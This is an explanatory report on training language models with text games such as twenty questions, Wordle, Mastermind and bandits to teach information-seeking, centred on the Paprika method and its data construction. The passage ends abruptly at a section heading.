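# Training language models on many text games to teach general information-seeking

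## What is information-seeking, and why teach it with text games?

Information-seeking means finding out what you need to know before acting or answering. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and software agents, often need to do this because the requests they receive are incomplete. When a customer writes that a phone has stopped working, or a patient mentions a pain, the sensible next step is to ask a question. Models often ask a poor one or answer too soon. One proposed remedy is to have a model play many text games in which something is hidden, and reward it for playing whole games well, so that it learns habits of inquiry that also help with other tasks. The best-known example is Paprika, a training method introduced in *Training a Generally Curious Agent* by Tajwar, Jiang and colleagues (2025), most of them at Carnegie Mellon University.

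### A game and its terms

In twenty questions, one player thinks of something and the other has up to twenty yes-or-no questions to find out what it is. If the secret is "apple", the questioner might ask whether it is an animal (no), whether people eat it (yes), whether it grows on trees (yes) and whether it is a citrus fruit (no), then guess "apple" on the fifth turn and win.

A *task* is a concrete problem with one hidden answer, such as finding "apple". A *task family* is the set of all tasks that share the game's rules but have different answers, such as "violin" or "thunder" (Tajwar and colleagues write "task group"). The player is a language model. The *environment* is the program or second language model that answers the player and reports success. An *episode* is one play of one task, from the first prompt to success, failure or the turn limit, and a *trajectory* is the full record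 of its messages and replies in order. The player's *policy* is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next message a probability, given the trajectory so far. In Paprika's games, the environment gives no score for individual questions, only a *final reward* at the end of the episode, and a quick win ranks above a slow one.

Games like this are *partially observable*. The player sees the replies but never the full state of the game, which includes the secret, so it has to work from the history of the conversation. On each turn, the player can explore by asking a question that narrows the possibilities, or exploit what it has already learned by making a guess. Guessing "apple" on the second turn might win but will nearly always waste a turn. Asking more questions when only one candidate remains also wastes turns.

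### What a question is worth

Information theory puts a number on the difference between a good question and a bad one. If $N$ answers are equally likely, the player's uncertainty, or entropy, is $\log_2 N$ bits. The *expected information gain* of a question is the uncertainty before it minus the average uncertainty after it, where each possible reply counts in proportion to its probability:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q) = H(Y) - \sum_a P(a \mid q)\,H(Y \mid q, a)$$

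Here $Y$ is the hidden answer, $a$ a possible reply to question $q$, and $H$ the entropy.

If there are 64 equally likely answers, identifying the right one takes 6 bits of information. A question that splits them 32/32 leaves 32 candidates whatever the reply, so it provides exactly 1 bit and 5 remain. A question that only 4 of the 64 answers would make true is less informative on average. A yes leaves 4 candidates (2 bits) and so provides 4 bits, but it has only a one in sixteen chance. A no leaves 60 candidates (5.91 bits) and provides about 0.09 bits. The average is 4/64 × 4 + 60/64 × 0.09, or about 0.34 bits. Asking about one particular answer, a 1/63 split, provides about 0.12 bits on average. No yes-or-no question can average more than 1 bit, so a player who must be sure of the answer needs to allow for at least six questions, and six are enough only if each one halves the remaining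 candidates.

In *GuessingGame* (2025), a study of games with open-ended questions, an increase of one standard deviation in information gain was associated with 43% shorter games. A program can also use the measure during play without any training. One method in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) has the model draft five questions and ask the one with the highest estimated gain. But calculating the gain requires a list of candidates with probabilities, which ordinary conversation doesn't provide. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a substitute pool of candidates, and human judges agreed with the resulting scores about which question was better in 76.5% of 200 pairs. The measure also covers only the next question and doesn't capture whether the player uses the reply well.

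### Learning how to find out

Paprika does not reward information gain directly. Its designers reward outcomes and expect better questions to follow. What they want from training is *in-context adaptation*: the model changes its behaviour within an episode in response to feedback, while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed. Tajwar and colleagues score a policy $\pi$ on a task family $G$ by its average final reward,

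$$\mathrm{Perf}(G) = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{\tau \in G} \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \pi \circ \tau}\,[r(h)]$$

where $\tau$ is a task, $h$ a trajectory that the policy produces on it, and $r(h)$ the final reward. They train on one set of families and state the goal as a high score on families outside that set.

Memorising answers does not meet that goal. A model that has seen "apple" many times in training may guess "apple" more often, which raises its score on familiar words without improving its questions. The goal also differs from curiosity as the term is usually used in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), where an agent earns a bonus for reaching states it has not seen before. A question can be new without giving the player any information about the secret. Paprika has "curious" in its title but does not use such a bonus.

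The idea of training a model to learn new tasks, rather than to solve one, comes from meta-reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes as learning to reinforcement learn. Its example is a robot cook that must work in an unfamiliar kitchen. Training the robot from scratch there would take too long and might be dangerous, and training it in a single practice kitchen would teach it only about that kitchen. The trainers therefore use many kitchens and reward the robot for how well it performs after a brief look around each one. This training has a slow outer loop, which changes the model's weights across many tasks, and a fast inner loop, in which the model adapts to the current task. In text games, the outer loop is fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) on many episodes, and the inner loop is what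 happens between the first and last questions of an episode.

Beck and colleagues also show that meta-learning is equivalent to a single partially observable problem in which the hidden part includes the identity of the task. In principle, a policy that takes the full history into account is enough to solve it, and a language model that reads the conversation so far is already a policy of that form. However, they note that meta-learning needs far more training data than ordinary learning, and that the way of learning it fits to the training tasks may work less well on others.

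In *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed the form of this idea that work on language models later adopted. At DeepMind, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning agents on many small tasks and saved the complete learning histories, including the early mistakes. They then trained a transformer, the type of network that language models use, to predict each next action from the history before it. Because the agents improve over the course of each history, the network can predict their actions well only by learning how they improve. On new tasks, the trained network improved by trial and error with its weights fixed. One test used ten levers with hidden payouts. In training, the rewards were mostly under odd-numbered levers, and for the test the experimenters moved them to even-numbered ones. The network handled the switch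 better than the rival methods did. A comparison network trained only on expert play did poorly with or without the switch, presumably because an expert who already knows where the reward is never demonstrates how to look for it.

### Two bandit studies

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary language models explore without such training, a question the work above left open. It used the multi-armed bandit, the simplest problem that sets exploring against exploiting. The player chooses among several levers, or arms, each with an unknown chance of paying out, and learns only about the arm it pulls. The main version had five arms, of which the best paid 60% of the time and the other four 40%. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 played mostly over 100 rounds, under 32 prompt designs, though GPT-4 was tested on only some of them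 because it was expensive.

The only configuration that explored well was GPT-4 with a prompt that hinted that exploring matters, summarized each arm's average result, and told the model to reason step by step before choosing. In the other configurations, the model usually failed because it stopped choosing the best arm after some opening rounds and never returned to it. With the plainest prompt, GPT-4 did this in more than 60% of twenty 500-round runs. In a separate comparison using forty 200-round runs, the successful configuration never chose the best arm during the second half in 3% of runs, compared with 2% for UCB, a standard algorithm. The rate rose to 12% when the experimenters gave the model only the raw list of results instead of the summary.

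Some of this was not visible in the scores. Over 100 rounds, GPT-4 with the plainest prompt had a higher median reward than UCB (0.63 against 0.55 on a rescaled measure), although in half of its runs it never chose the best arm in the last fifty rounds. In the other runs it had settled on the best arm by luck. Its reward clearly fell behind only in the longer runs. Krishnamurthy and colleagues concluded that models may need further training before they explore reliably in complex settings, where nobody will summarize the earlier rounds for them.

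The upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm scores each arm by adding a bonus, $\alpha\sqrt{\log t / N_t(a)}$, to the arm's average reward so far. Here $t$ is the round, $N_t(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has pulled arm $a$, and $\alpha$ sets how much it explores. It then pulls the arm with the highest score. An arm it has rarely pulled has a small $N_t(a)$ and so a large bonus, which guarantees that the algorithm will eventually pull it again.

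Nie, Su and colleagues (2024), in *EVOLvE*, taught language models to imitate this rule. They let UCB play, wrote its games out as text, and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, to predict UCB's next choice from the history. They measured each player's win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models and methods, over 16 bandit set-ups, in which it earned significantly more. Fine-tuning raised Flash's win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%. The larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, without training, reached 45.5% with the same raw history and 60.0% with a summary, while UCB itself reached 90.6%. Some of the skill carried over to harder bandits. Flash trained on easy problems with five arms had a win rate of 48.4% on hard ones with twenty, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model with a summarised history. The result depended on how the history was presented. When both training and testing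 used a condensed history instead of the raw list, the fine-tuned model's win rate was only 28.3%.

Tajwar and colleagues built on these two studies and gave three reasons for going beyond the second. They wanted exploration in richer settings than bandits. Most tasks have no algorithm like UCB to imitate; for example, nobody has an optimal procedure for interviewing a murder suspect. And no one can collect data for every task that matters. So they had the model play the games itself and learn from its better attempts.

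### How newer models do

GPT-4 and Llama 2 date from 2023, so the case for special training needs newer evidence, and the results on bandits are mixed. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested Qwen3-32B, OLMo 3.1 32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on three-armed bandits. It measured regret, the reward lost by not pulling the best arm, on a scale from 0 (always the best arm) to 1 (always the worst). When the arms had meaningless names, Qwen3 and Gemini scored 0.15 or 0.16, level with UCB's 0.15, while OLMo did worse, at 0.29 to 0.47. When the arm that paid least was labeled "Highest", Qwen3's regret rose to between 0.71 and 0.90, and OLMo's to between 0.79 and 1.00. Gemini's regret stayed much lower under that label (0.17 to 0.27) but reached 0.56 in a clothing scenario where everyday knowledge pointed to the wrong item.

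The parity with UCB deserves less weight than the failures. In that comparison, each arm gave the same reward every time, so pulling each arm once was enough to identify the best one. The prompt also followed the design that had worked best for Krishnamurthy and colleagues, including the summary. A model that fails under those conditions is either relying on an arm's name over its rewards or not trying the arms to learn their rewards.

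Agents also still commit early to one option. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents chose fifty times between two fellow agents of unequal quality, in thirty separate runs. In most runs they chose the better one either almost every time or almost never, so they had picked a partner within the first few rounds and stayed, sometimes with the worse one. Explicit instructions help in some cases. In *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025), GPT-4 had the lowest regret when the prompt told it to explore, and models without that instruction often settled early on a poor option. Simply giving agents time to explore helps less. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) gave agents up to 100 steps to look around an environment before they received any task, and found that poor exploration could leave an agent worse at the later task than one that had not explored. *What Do LLM Agents Know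 About Their World?* (2026) offers a plausible cause. Developers usually optimise agents to finish a given task in few steps, which gives agents little incentive to look around.

Tests in which models ask questions are closer to the games in this report than tests in which they pull levers. In *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026) gave models 30 turns to identify one of the world's 40 most populous cities by asking yes-or-no questions, which requires 5.32 bits of information. Llama-3.1-8B, the model from which Paprika starts, won 81% of its games but took almost 19 turns on average and gained 0.35 bits a turn. Some models did much better when they wrote out their reasoning before each question. Qwen3-8B won 8% of games without written reasoning and 94% with it, gaining 0.41 bits a turn. When Llama was shown a list of the cities still in play,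 it won every game, taking 9.3 turns and gaining 0.64 bits a turn. Much of its difficulty therefore seems to be in keeping track of the remaining possibilities, though the list also told it which 40 cities were in the pool to begin with.

The broadest recent test, by Huang and colleagues, includes GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, though not the strongest systems now in use. Most of its problems are missing a known number of facts, which the model must request one at a time. On logic puzzles, the models almost always noticed that something was missing but misjudged how much. With two facts missing, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. When asked to name the smallest sufficient set of facts, no model was right more than 40% of the time with two missing or 20% with three, and telling them the correct number helped only a little. They also tended to stop asking too early. The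 same models solved the logic puzzles when the experimenters supplied the missing facts, so their weakness was in asking for information.

In twenty questions, the models' early questions eliminated most of the candidates, but later ones often failed to separate the few similar candidates that remained. When Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished dialogues and asked for the answer, some found it far more reliably than others, so using replies well is a separate skill from asking good questions. The need for training that motivated Paprika in 2025 has since narrowed, at least for simple bandits with neutral labels. Models still need to learn when to stop and how to separate the last few candidates.

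### Why games, and the obvious doubt

Training data for information-seeking is scarce because, as Tajwar and colleagues point out, most text that people write doesn't record someone asking a question, getting a reply and changing course. Putting an untrained model to work with real customers or patients would produce such records, but also serious and perhaps dangerous mistakes. Games avoid that harm and can restart with a new secret as often as the trainers like. They also end in a result that a program or a second model can check, so the trainers avoid the hard job of grading each question. Paprika's ten families of games range from word puzzles to simulated customer service. Games still take resources to play, and in Paprika playing them takes more than updating the model.

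Training on a game may teach a model only that game. A player can get better at twenty questions by learning that "Is it alive?" is a good opening, which doesn't help in Mastermind. Beck and colleagues' warning about generality applies here, and Qwen3's collapse under misleading labels shows how much a change of wording alone can hurt a model that looked competent. Games are also simpler than many real tasks. Twenty questions has a single definite answer and a truthful partner, and a wrong guess uses up only one turn, whereas a support agent that guesses wrong may have told a customer to wipe a phone. Stopping too early is one of the faults that Huang and colleagues found, and a game with such a small penalty for a premature guess may be a poor way to train a model out of it.

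A good way to test whether a model has learned general information-seeking is to train it on every family of games but one, then test it on the family left out. A high score there is stronger evidence the more that family differs from the training games. Higher scores on new words in a familiar game are not enough, because the model may have learned only how to play that game.

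## What games are in the suites, and what does each one demand?

Tajwar and colleagues required every game in Paprika to run entirely in text, take several turns and hide part of its state. They also required the families of games to call for different strategies. The suite has ten families, with 8,426 training tasks and 3,003 test tasks.

| Family | Training tasks | Test tasks | Turn limit | Environment | Written reasoning |
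|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | 1,499 | 367 | 20 | Language model | No |
| Guess my city | 500 | 185 | 20 | Language model | No |
| Customer service | 628 | 200 | 20 | Language model | No |
| Murder mystery | 203 | 50 | 20 | Language model | No |
| Wordle | 1,515 | 800 | 6 | Program | Yes |
| Mastermind | 1,000 | 500 | 12 | Program | Yes |
| Battleship | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | Program | Yes |
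| Minesweeper | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | Program | Yes |
| Cellular automata | 1,000 | 500 | 6 | Program | Yes |
| Bandit best arm | 81 | 1 | 21 | Program | Yes |

The player writes out its reasoning before each move in all six families that a program runs, but not in the four that a language model runs. This makes the two groups hard to compare, since a difference in scores could come from the written reasoning as easily as from the kind of environment. The program families also require a fixed answer format and count a reply that breaks it as a loss, so a higher score there may partly reflect better formatting. The bandit family has only one test task, but the program partly makes up for this by drawing new hidden payouts for each of 100 trials.

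### Asking in ordinary language

In twenty questions, the player learns what kind of thing the secret is, such as a piece of clothing, and then asks yes-or-no questions to identify it. The secrets include famous people, historical events and scientific concepts. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the secrets and answers the questions. Its instructions require an exact match. If the secret is software engineering, it answers no when asked whether the occupation is engineer, but yes when asked whether it is a type of engineering. A player that reads the no too broadly will rule out the right area, so it has to word its questions carefully.

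In Guess my city, the player can ask open questions about food, climate, landmarks and so on, but may not ask directly for the name of the city or country. An answer can therefore give more than 1 bit of information, the limit for a yes-or-no question. Asking whether the city is on the coast still only splits the candidates in two, but the answer to a question about landmarks may nearly identify the city. The player has to find questions whose answers vary from city to city. Each guess uses one of the twenty turns.

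In murder mystery, the player is a detective who may inspect one object or question one person per turn. In one task, a curator dies during an exhibition at a Tokyo museum. The opening text lists three suspects and mentions a janitor who was cleaning nearby. The janitor is the killer, and the evidence includes her fingerprints on the exhibit case and forged documents in her locker. The simulated characters evade questions and may cast suspicion on others.

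An accusation ends the episode, right or wrong, so murder mystery is the only one of the ten families in which the player decides when it knows enough and loses if it decides too early. Stopping too early was one of the faults that Huang and colleagues found in current models, yet this family supplies only 203 of the training tasks, about 2.4%. Four people are named at the start, so a player that accuses one at random has a fair chance of being right. A win is therefore weaker evidence of a good investigation than a win at Mastermind, where a blind guess succeeds once in 10,000 times.

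### The refrigerator case

Customer service has three roles. The *player* acts as a support agent and receives only the complaint, for example that a refrigerator keeps beeping and doesn't cool properly. The *simulated customer*, played by GPT-4o-mini, receives both the complaint and its cause, in this case a slightly open door. Its instructions are to answer briefly, like someone without technical knowledge, and never to volunteer the cause. When the player suggests a remedy, the simulated customer works out and reports what would happen. If the remedy is right, it replies with a fixed phrase that marks the task as solved. The *judge*, a separate conversation with GPT-4o-mini, then compares the player's message with the true solution and decides whether the player really solved the task.

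In Tajwar and colleagues' example, the player asks in one message about the temperature setting and whether the doors are closed properly. In the comparable case given in the judge's instructions, a car won't start because it has no fuel, and the agent only has to suggest checking the fuel level. By that standard, the player has solved the problem, even though it asked about two possible causes at once. The player's instructions call for short messages but don't limit it to one question, so a player could win quickly by putting several likely causes in each message, without working out which one is real. The murder mystery instructions avoid this problem by allowing only one action per turn.

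### Codes, grids and levers

Wordle gives the player six attempts to find a five-letter word. After each attempt, a program marks every letter as correct, present elsewhere in the word, or absent. Because each of the five letters gets one of three marks, a guess can give far more information than a yes-or-no question. Sometimes the best guess is a word the player already knows is wrong, because it tests letters that earlier guesses left out.

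In Mastermind, the player has twelve turns to guess a hidden four-digit code, in which digits may repeat. After each guess, the player learns only the number of *exact matches*, which are digits in the right position, and *partial matches*, which are further digits that appear in the code but in a different position. If the code is 5959 and the player guesses 5789, the reply is two exact matches and no partial ones, because the 5 and the 9 are in the right positions and the 7 and the 8 aren't in the code. The reply doesn't indicate which digits matched.

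The player can now count the codes that would have produced the same reply. There are six ways to choose which two of the four positions are exact. Each of the other two positions can hold any digit except the two unmatched digits of the guess, which leaves eight choices for each:

$$6 \times 8 \times 8 = 384$$

The guess has cut 10,000 candidates to 384, a gain of $\log_2(10{,}000/384)$, or about 4.7 bits. That reply was lucky, since a first guess with four different digits gains about 2.7 bits on average over all possible codes. The most common reply, no exact matches and one partial, leaves 3,048 codes and gains only 1.7 bits. Identifying the code takes 13.3 bits in all, so a player has to combine the replies from several turns. Llama-3.1-8B, Paprika's starting model, solved only 38.9% of the training codes at least once in 100 attempts at each.

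In Battleship, the player searches for three hidden ships, which cover five, four and two squares. In the printed example the grid is six by six, so the player has 20 shots to hit 11 of 36 squares and can miss nine times. The player explores until it hits a ship, then exploits the hit by firing at the neighbouring squares. The program names the kind of ship that was hit, so the player knows how many squares it covers. During exploration, a shot near the centre is twice as likely to hit the five-square carrier as a shot in a corner if every placement is equally likely, because more placements cross the centre.

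In Minesweeper, the player opens squares on a grid that contains mines. A safe square shows how many of its neighbours are mined, and a square with no mined neighbours opens those around it automatically. The player wins by opening every safe square within 20 turns and loses immediately by opening a mine, so a move made to gain information can also lose the game. In one five-by-five example, opening the centre uncovers 22 squares at once. Three remain, two of them at the left end of the top row. The third square of that row shows a 1 and has only one unopened neighbour, the second square, so that square holds a mine. The square below the corner also shows a 1, and this mine accounts for it, so the corner must be safe, and opening it wins the game.

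Unlike the bandits in the earlier studies, the bandit family scores only the player's final answer. The player pulls levers for 20 turns, then names the one it thinks pays out most often. The best lever pays 60% to 70% of the time and the others at most 40%. Because payouts along the way earn nothing, the player's only reason to keep pulling a lever that seems good is to learn more about it. Tajwar and colleagues chose this version mainly because writing out reasoning over hundreds of turns would have taken too much computation, and over only 20 turns models differ little in the reward they lose. Because the number of pulls is fixed, the player never has to decide when to stop.

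### A toy version of debugging

Tajwar and colleagues describe the cellular automata family as a toy case of debugging, in which a programmer writes code, runs it and corrects it. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that all change at once. A cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its left and right neighbours. The row wraps around, so the first and last cells are neighbours. A rule gives a new value for each of the eight patterns that three cells can form, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules.

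The player sees up to three rows, each before and after one step, and must state a rule that turns the inputs into the outputs. If the rule fails, the program shows what it would have produced, and the player tries again, within a limit of six turns. In the printed example, the row 10011100 becomes 11110011. Its second cell is a 0 with a 1 on its left and a 0 on its right, and it turns into a 1, so the rule must map the pattern 100 to 1. Reading every cell in the three rows this way determines the output for seven of the eight patterns. The eighth, 101, never occurs, so two rules fit the evidence and either one wins.

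So a careful player can win on its first turn. The feedback on a wrong answer adds nothing about the hidden rule, because the player already has the true outputs and could have worked out its own rule's outputs. The game rewards checking and correcting an answer, which is useful for an agent that writes code but isn't information-seeking. Real debugging often involves trying new inputs to see where a program fails, but here the player can't choose the inputs.

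### Who answers the player

Wordle uses a program as its environment because Tajwar and colleagues found that models such as GPT-4o-mini couldn't give accurate feedback. This is probably because language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes it hard to compare words letter by letter. A single wrong mark can lead a player to rule out the secret word and lose despite reasoning correctly. Training on such games would teach the player to distrust the feedback.

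However, a program's feedback can mislead if its rule is badly written. In the Wordle example, the secret is "toast" and the guess is "boost". The program marks the second letter, an o, as correct and the third letter, also an o, as present in a different position. The usual Wordle rules would mark the third letter as absent, because "toast" has only one o and the second letter has already matched it. A model that applies the usual rules could rule out "toast", because this feedback would mean that the secret has two o's. The Mastermind instructions prevent a similar confusion by specifying that each digit in the code counts only once.

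Open-ended games need a language model to respond to the player because nobody can list in advance everything a player might ask about a refrigerator or a crime scene. Tajwar and colleagues considered existing text adventures for their detective game, but those games accept only commands from a fixed list. Models had difficulty playing them because the games don't recognize a sensible action if it is worded differently. GPT-4o-mini can respond to any wording, but it makes factual mistakes. In guess my city, it often treated Kiev and Kyiv as different cities. The larger GPT-4o never made that mistake in the games they examined, but using it throughout was too expensive.

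Some safeguards combine the two approaches. In twenty questions, a program checks that each reply is yes, no or the fixed phrase for success, and discards the episode if the model can't produce one of these in five attempts. A program can't check free-form replies this way, such as a sentence about a city's food. These four families also have a judge, because a simulated partner may give away the answer or accept a false win. In murder mystery, the environment ends the game after any accusation, and only the judge compares the accusation with the true culprit.

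### Other suites

Paprika took twenty questions and guess my city from *LMRL Gym* (2023), by Abdulhai, White and colleagues. They complained that even the best models of the time rarely asked clarifying questions or took actions that would help them make better decisions several turns later. They built the suite to compare reinforcement learning methods on such problems, and supplied software for training on recorded games. Their twenty questions had 159 secrets and their city game had 91. Tajwar and colleagues wrote larger sets that don't overlap with these, so they could use the older secrets as an extra test.

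Guertler, Cheng and colleagues (2025) report in *TextArena* that LMRL-Gym has five single-player games and three two-player games. Their own suite, also called TextArena, had at least 57 games at release and 74 by publication. Of those 74, only 16 are for one player, while 47 are for two and 11 are for more. The suite uses a version of the Gym interface, a common set of commands for starting an episode, sending a move and receiving the next observation. Models can also play online against each other and against people. The TrueSkill rating system updates each player's estimated strength after every match, and all human players share one leaderboard entry.

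A relative rating has no upper limit, so it can still distinguish between models when they are all very good. But it can't show whether the leading model asks good questions or only better ones than its rivals. Guertler and colleagues also warn that their ratings partly reflect whether a model understands the rules and format, and some models accidentally reveal their cards or secret role. They suggest the games as a source of training data, but leave that to future work.

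*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these suites and the furthest from question-asking. It contains 362 games in nine groups, which include puzzles, mazes, dungeon exploration and arcade games. It counts each game as one task, but a game can generate many instances, so the 362 tasks are more comparable to Paprika's ten families than to its 8,426 training tasks. The player sees the board as a grid of text characters with a legend and a status display, and replies with a named action such as a move to the right. In 303 of the games, an episode lasts at most 512 steps and gives a total reward between −1 and 1, which makes these games easier to combine in training.

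| Suite | Size | Interface | Intended use |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMRL-Gym | 8 games | Text, Gym-style | Comparing reinforcement learning methods |
| Paprika | 10 families, 8,426 training tasks | Chat messages | Training general information-seeking |
| TextArena | 74 games | Text, Gym-style, with online matches | Ranking models and people; possible training |
| GlyphBench | 362 games in nine groups | Character grids and named actions | Training, testing and studying how models learn |

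The way a game presents its board can greatly affect a model's score. In Craftax, a survival game with nine floors, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol earned 11.4% of the maximum reward when given the board as a character grid, 3.7% when given images, and 0.3% when given the game's original text output, which lists each square by its coordinates. These are averages over only five episodes, and the formats don't contain exactly the same details. Still, a low score in a text game may mean that the model couldn't work out the board's layout, even if it is good at exploring.

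Creus Castanyer and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on 100 of their games. On new instances of the same games, its average reward rose from 0.012 to 0.319 within 100 training steps. They then gave it 3,100 problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of direct-answer puzzles in algebra, graphs and other subjects. It solved 63.5% of them, compared with 56.0% before training. The same model solved 62.3% when trained on mathematics instead, and 59.0% when trained on code.

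The gain over the untrained model is clear, but the lead over mathematics training is slight. That lead comes from a single training run for each subject and appears only when the models may write up to about 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) per answer. The model trained on mathematics did better with limits of 2,000 or 8,000 tokens. Part of the overall gain may come from shorter answers, since the share of answers that reached the largest limit fell from 22.6% to 6.5%. Training on games made no clear difference on competition mathematics or software repair.

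These results are at best indirect evidence that the model became better at seeking information. The experiment suggests that game practice can improve reasoning on other tasks, but Reasoning Gym's puzzles don't let the model ask for anything, and Creus Castanyer and colleagues didn't test it on GlyphBench games it hadn't practised.

### Inquiry, planning and dexterity

We can gauge how much a game rewards inquiry by imagining a player who already knows all the hidden facts. That player would need only one move to finish twenty questions, Wordle or Mastermind. Battleship would still take 11 shots, but none would need thought. In Craftax, a player with a complete map would still have to gather materials, make tools and survive nine floors, so much of the difficulty lies in planning. The sliding-tile puzzle in TextArena hides nothing. Arcade games mostly test control, meaning choosing the right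 movement at each step, although a text version removes the need for fast reactions.

An information-seeking game must hide facts and also let the player's moves affect what it learns, so the cellular automata don't qualify. Card games hide information too, but an opponent has reasons to conceal it, and a good player may do better by bluffing than by asking. The simulated suspects in murder mystery are the closest thing to such an opponent among Paprika's games.

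This distinction is hard to see in the usual classifications. *From Pixels to Digital Agents*, a review by Luo, Luo and colleagues (2026), sorts reinforcement learning environments by the abilities they require. It separates deduction from planning and control, and it records whether an environment hides part of its state, but none of its eight abilities is choosing what to find out. TextArena's ten skill labels don't include it either. The closest is uncertainty estimation, which Guertler and colleagues apply to guessing a number but not to Mastermind, although in both games the player uses feedback to find a hidden value.

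Longer games mix inquiry with other demands. *AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to generate adventure games with new objects, characters and rules, and tests agents for up to 500 steps. Some rules are never stated. In one game, enemies become stronger between midnight and one in the morning, and the player can discover this only by noticing when attacks do more damage. A dropped object may become useful 80 steps later, so the player also has to remember where it left things. Because the worlds are new, a model can't rely on what it has read about existing games, as it can rely on its knowledge of famous cities or common English words in other games. Even the best agent performed far worse than human players on a demanding game.

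A failure in such a game is harder to interpret than one in twenty questions, because the agent may have explored badly, forgotten what it found or planned poorly. Zhang and colleagues therefore measure exploration and memory separately from progress in the game. Separate measurements are less necessary for Paprika's short games, since most of them involve little besides searching for the answer.

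The short games also overlap with each other. In both Wordle and Mastermind, the player refines a guess using feedback on its parts, and guess my city is close to twenty questions with freer answers. A model trained without Mastermind still practises on Wordle. The bandit family has no similar game in the suite. Only its replies are random, so the player has to repeat a question before trusting the answer.

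## How can a model learn from whole games by comparing good and bad ones?

Most of Paprika's games have no expert player to copy, so Tajwar and colleagues had Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learn from its own games. The model plays many of the game families badly but sometimes wins. The researchers let it play every training task many times, then trained it to play more like its best games and less like its worse ones.

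### Many attempts at the same task

The model played each task 20 times, except in Mastermind, where it rarely won and played each task 100 times. That comes to almost 250,000 games, about 40% of them Mastermind. The model solved 38.9% of the Mastermind codes at least once. If every code were equally hard, that would mean it won about one game in 200, and with only 20 attempts at each code it would have solved fewer than 10% of them.

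Repeating a task is useful only if the games differ. A language model chooses each token at random, according to a list of probabilities. The sampler first raises each probability to the power $1/T$, where $T$ is a setting called the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities, so the model takes unusual options more often, but it also makes thousands of nonsensical tokens more likely.

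Tajwar and colleagues used a temperature of 1.5 together with *min-p sampling*, a method from *Turning Up the Heat* (2024) that removes unlikely tokens before each choice. Once the temperature has changed the probabilities, the sampler takes the highest one, $p_{\max}$, and discards every token whose probability is below

$$p_{\text{scaled}} = p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\text{base}}$ is a fixed fraction, 0.3 in Paprika.

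Suppose four sensible tokens have probabilities of 50%, 25%, 15% and 5%, and 500 nonsensical ones share the last 5% equally. At a temperature of 1.5, the nonsensical tokens together rise to 43%, so the text would soon become incoherent. The top token now has 25%, which puts the threshold at 7.5%. The fourth sensible token (5.4%) and all the nonsensical ones fall below it. The model chooses among the remaining three with probabilities of 48%, 30% and 22%, so the text is more varied than before but still coherent.

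The threshold rises with the model's confidence, so it removes nearly all the other tokens when one is almost certain but keeps many when many openings are about equally likely. Tajwar and colleagues chose both settings by trying several values on twenty questions and checking which produced the best trained model on a separate set of tasks. They then used the same settings for all ten families, though others might work better for grids or codes.

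### From games to training data

Before using the games, Tajwar and colleagues removed those in which the player broke the required answer format and those in which the judge rejected a reported win. Some false wins remained. They read 200 successful games from the four families in which a language model answers the player, and found that 3 of the wins were false. In one of these, the player guessed Santiago de Cuba. GPT-4o-mini replied that this was wrong and revealed the right city, Camagüey, which the player then repeated. The judge accepted the win because it checks whether the player's message names the right city.

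Three in 200 is 1.5%, but the rate may be higher among the fast wins that Paprika favours in its data, because a leaked answer tends to end a game early.

The remaining games went into two datasets, one of which contains only wins. In families where games vary in length, it includes one win of each length per task. If the model found "apple" in 5, 5, 9 and 14 turns, three of those four games would be included.

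The other dataset contains *preference pairs*, each made up of a better trajectory (the winner) and a worse one (the loser) on the same task. The winner is the game won in the fewest turns. Tajwar and colleagues drew the loser at random from the games that failed or took many more turns. For "apple", the winner would be a five-turn game, and the loser might be a failure or the 14-turn win.

| Family | Winning trajectories | Preference pairs | Tasks won at least once |
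|---|---|---|---|
| Twenty questions | 6,257 | 1,259 | 84.0% |
| Guess my city | 2,576 | 479 | 95.8% |
| Customer service | 1,467 | 603 | 96.0% |
| Murder mystery | 435 | 193 | 95.1% |
| Wordle | 1,453 | 687 | 45.3% |
| Mastermind | 889 | 389 | 38.9% |
| Battleship | 614 | 390 | 39.8% |
| Minesweeper | 1,089 | 465 | 46.6% |
| Cellular automata | 1,780 | 715 | 73.7% |
| Bandit best arm | 621 | 80 | 100.0% |
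| Total | 17,181 | 5,260 | |

Tajwar and colleagues describe this as about 22,500 trajectories, the number of wins plus the number of pairs. The model had to play about eleven times as many games to produce them.

The data also over-represent tasks the model could already do. Twenty questions and guess my city make up 24% of the training tasks but supply 51% of the winning trajectories, because the model often won those games, with wins at many different turn counts. The pairs are more evenly distributed, since each task supplies at most one. About 38% of the tasks supplied no pair, nearly always because the model never won them.

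Tajwar and colleagues found that pairing each winner with a random loser, rather than with the worst game, made the data more varied and led to better performance. This is plausible, since the worst games probably have a lot in common. Many would be full-length failures, and training data built only from those would contain the same gross mistakes repeatedly. A random loser can also be a slow win, which shows a subtler fault, such as a few wasted questions in an otherwise sound game.

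### Imitating the wins

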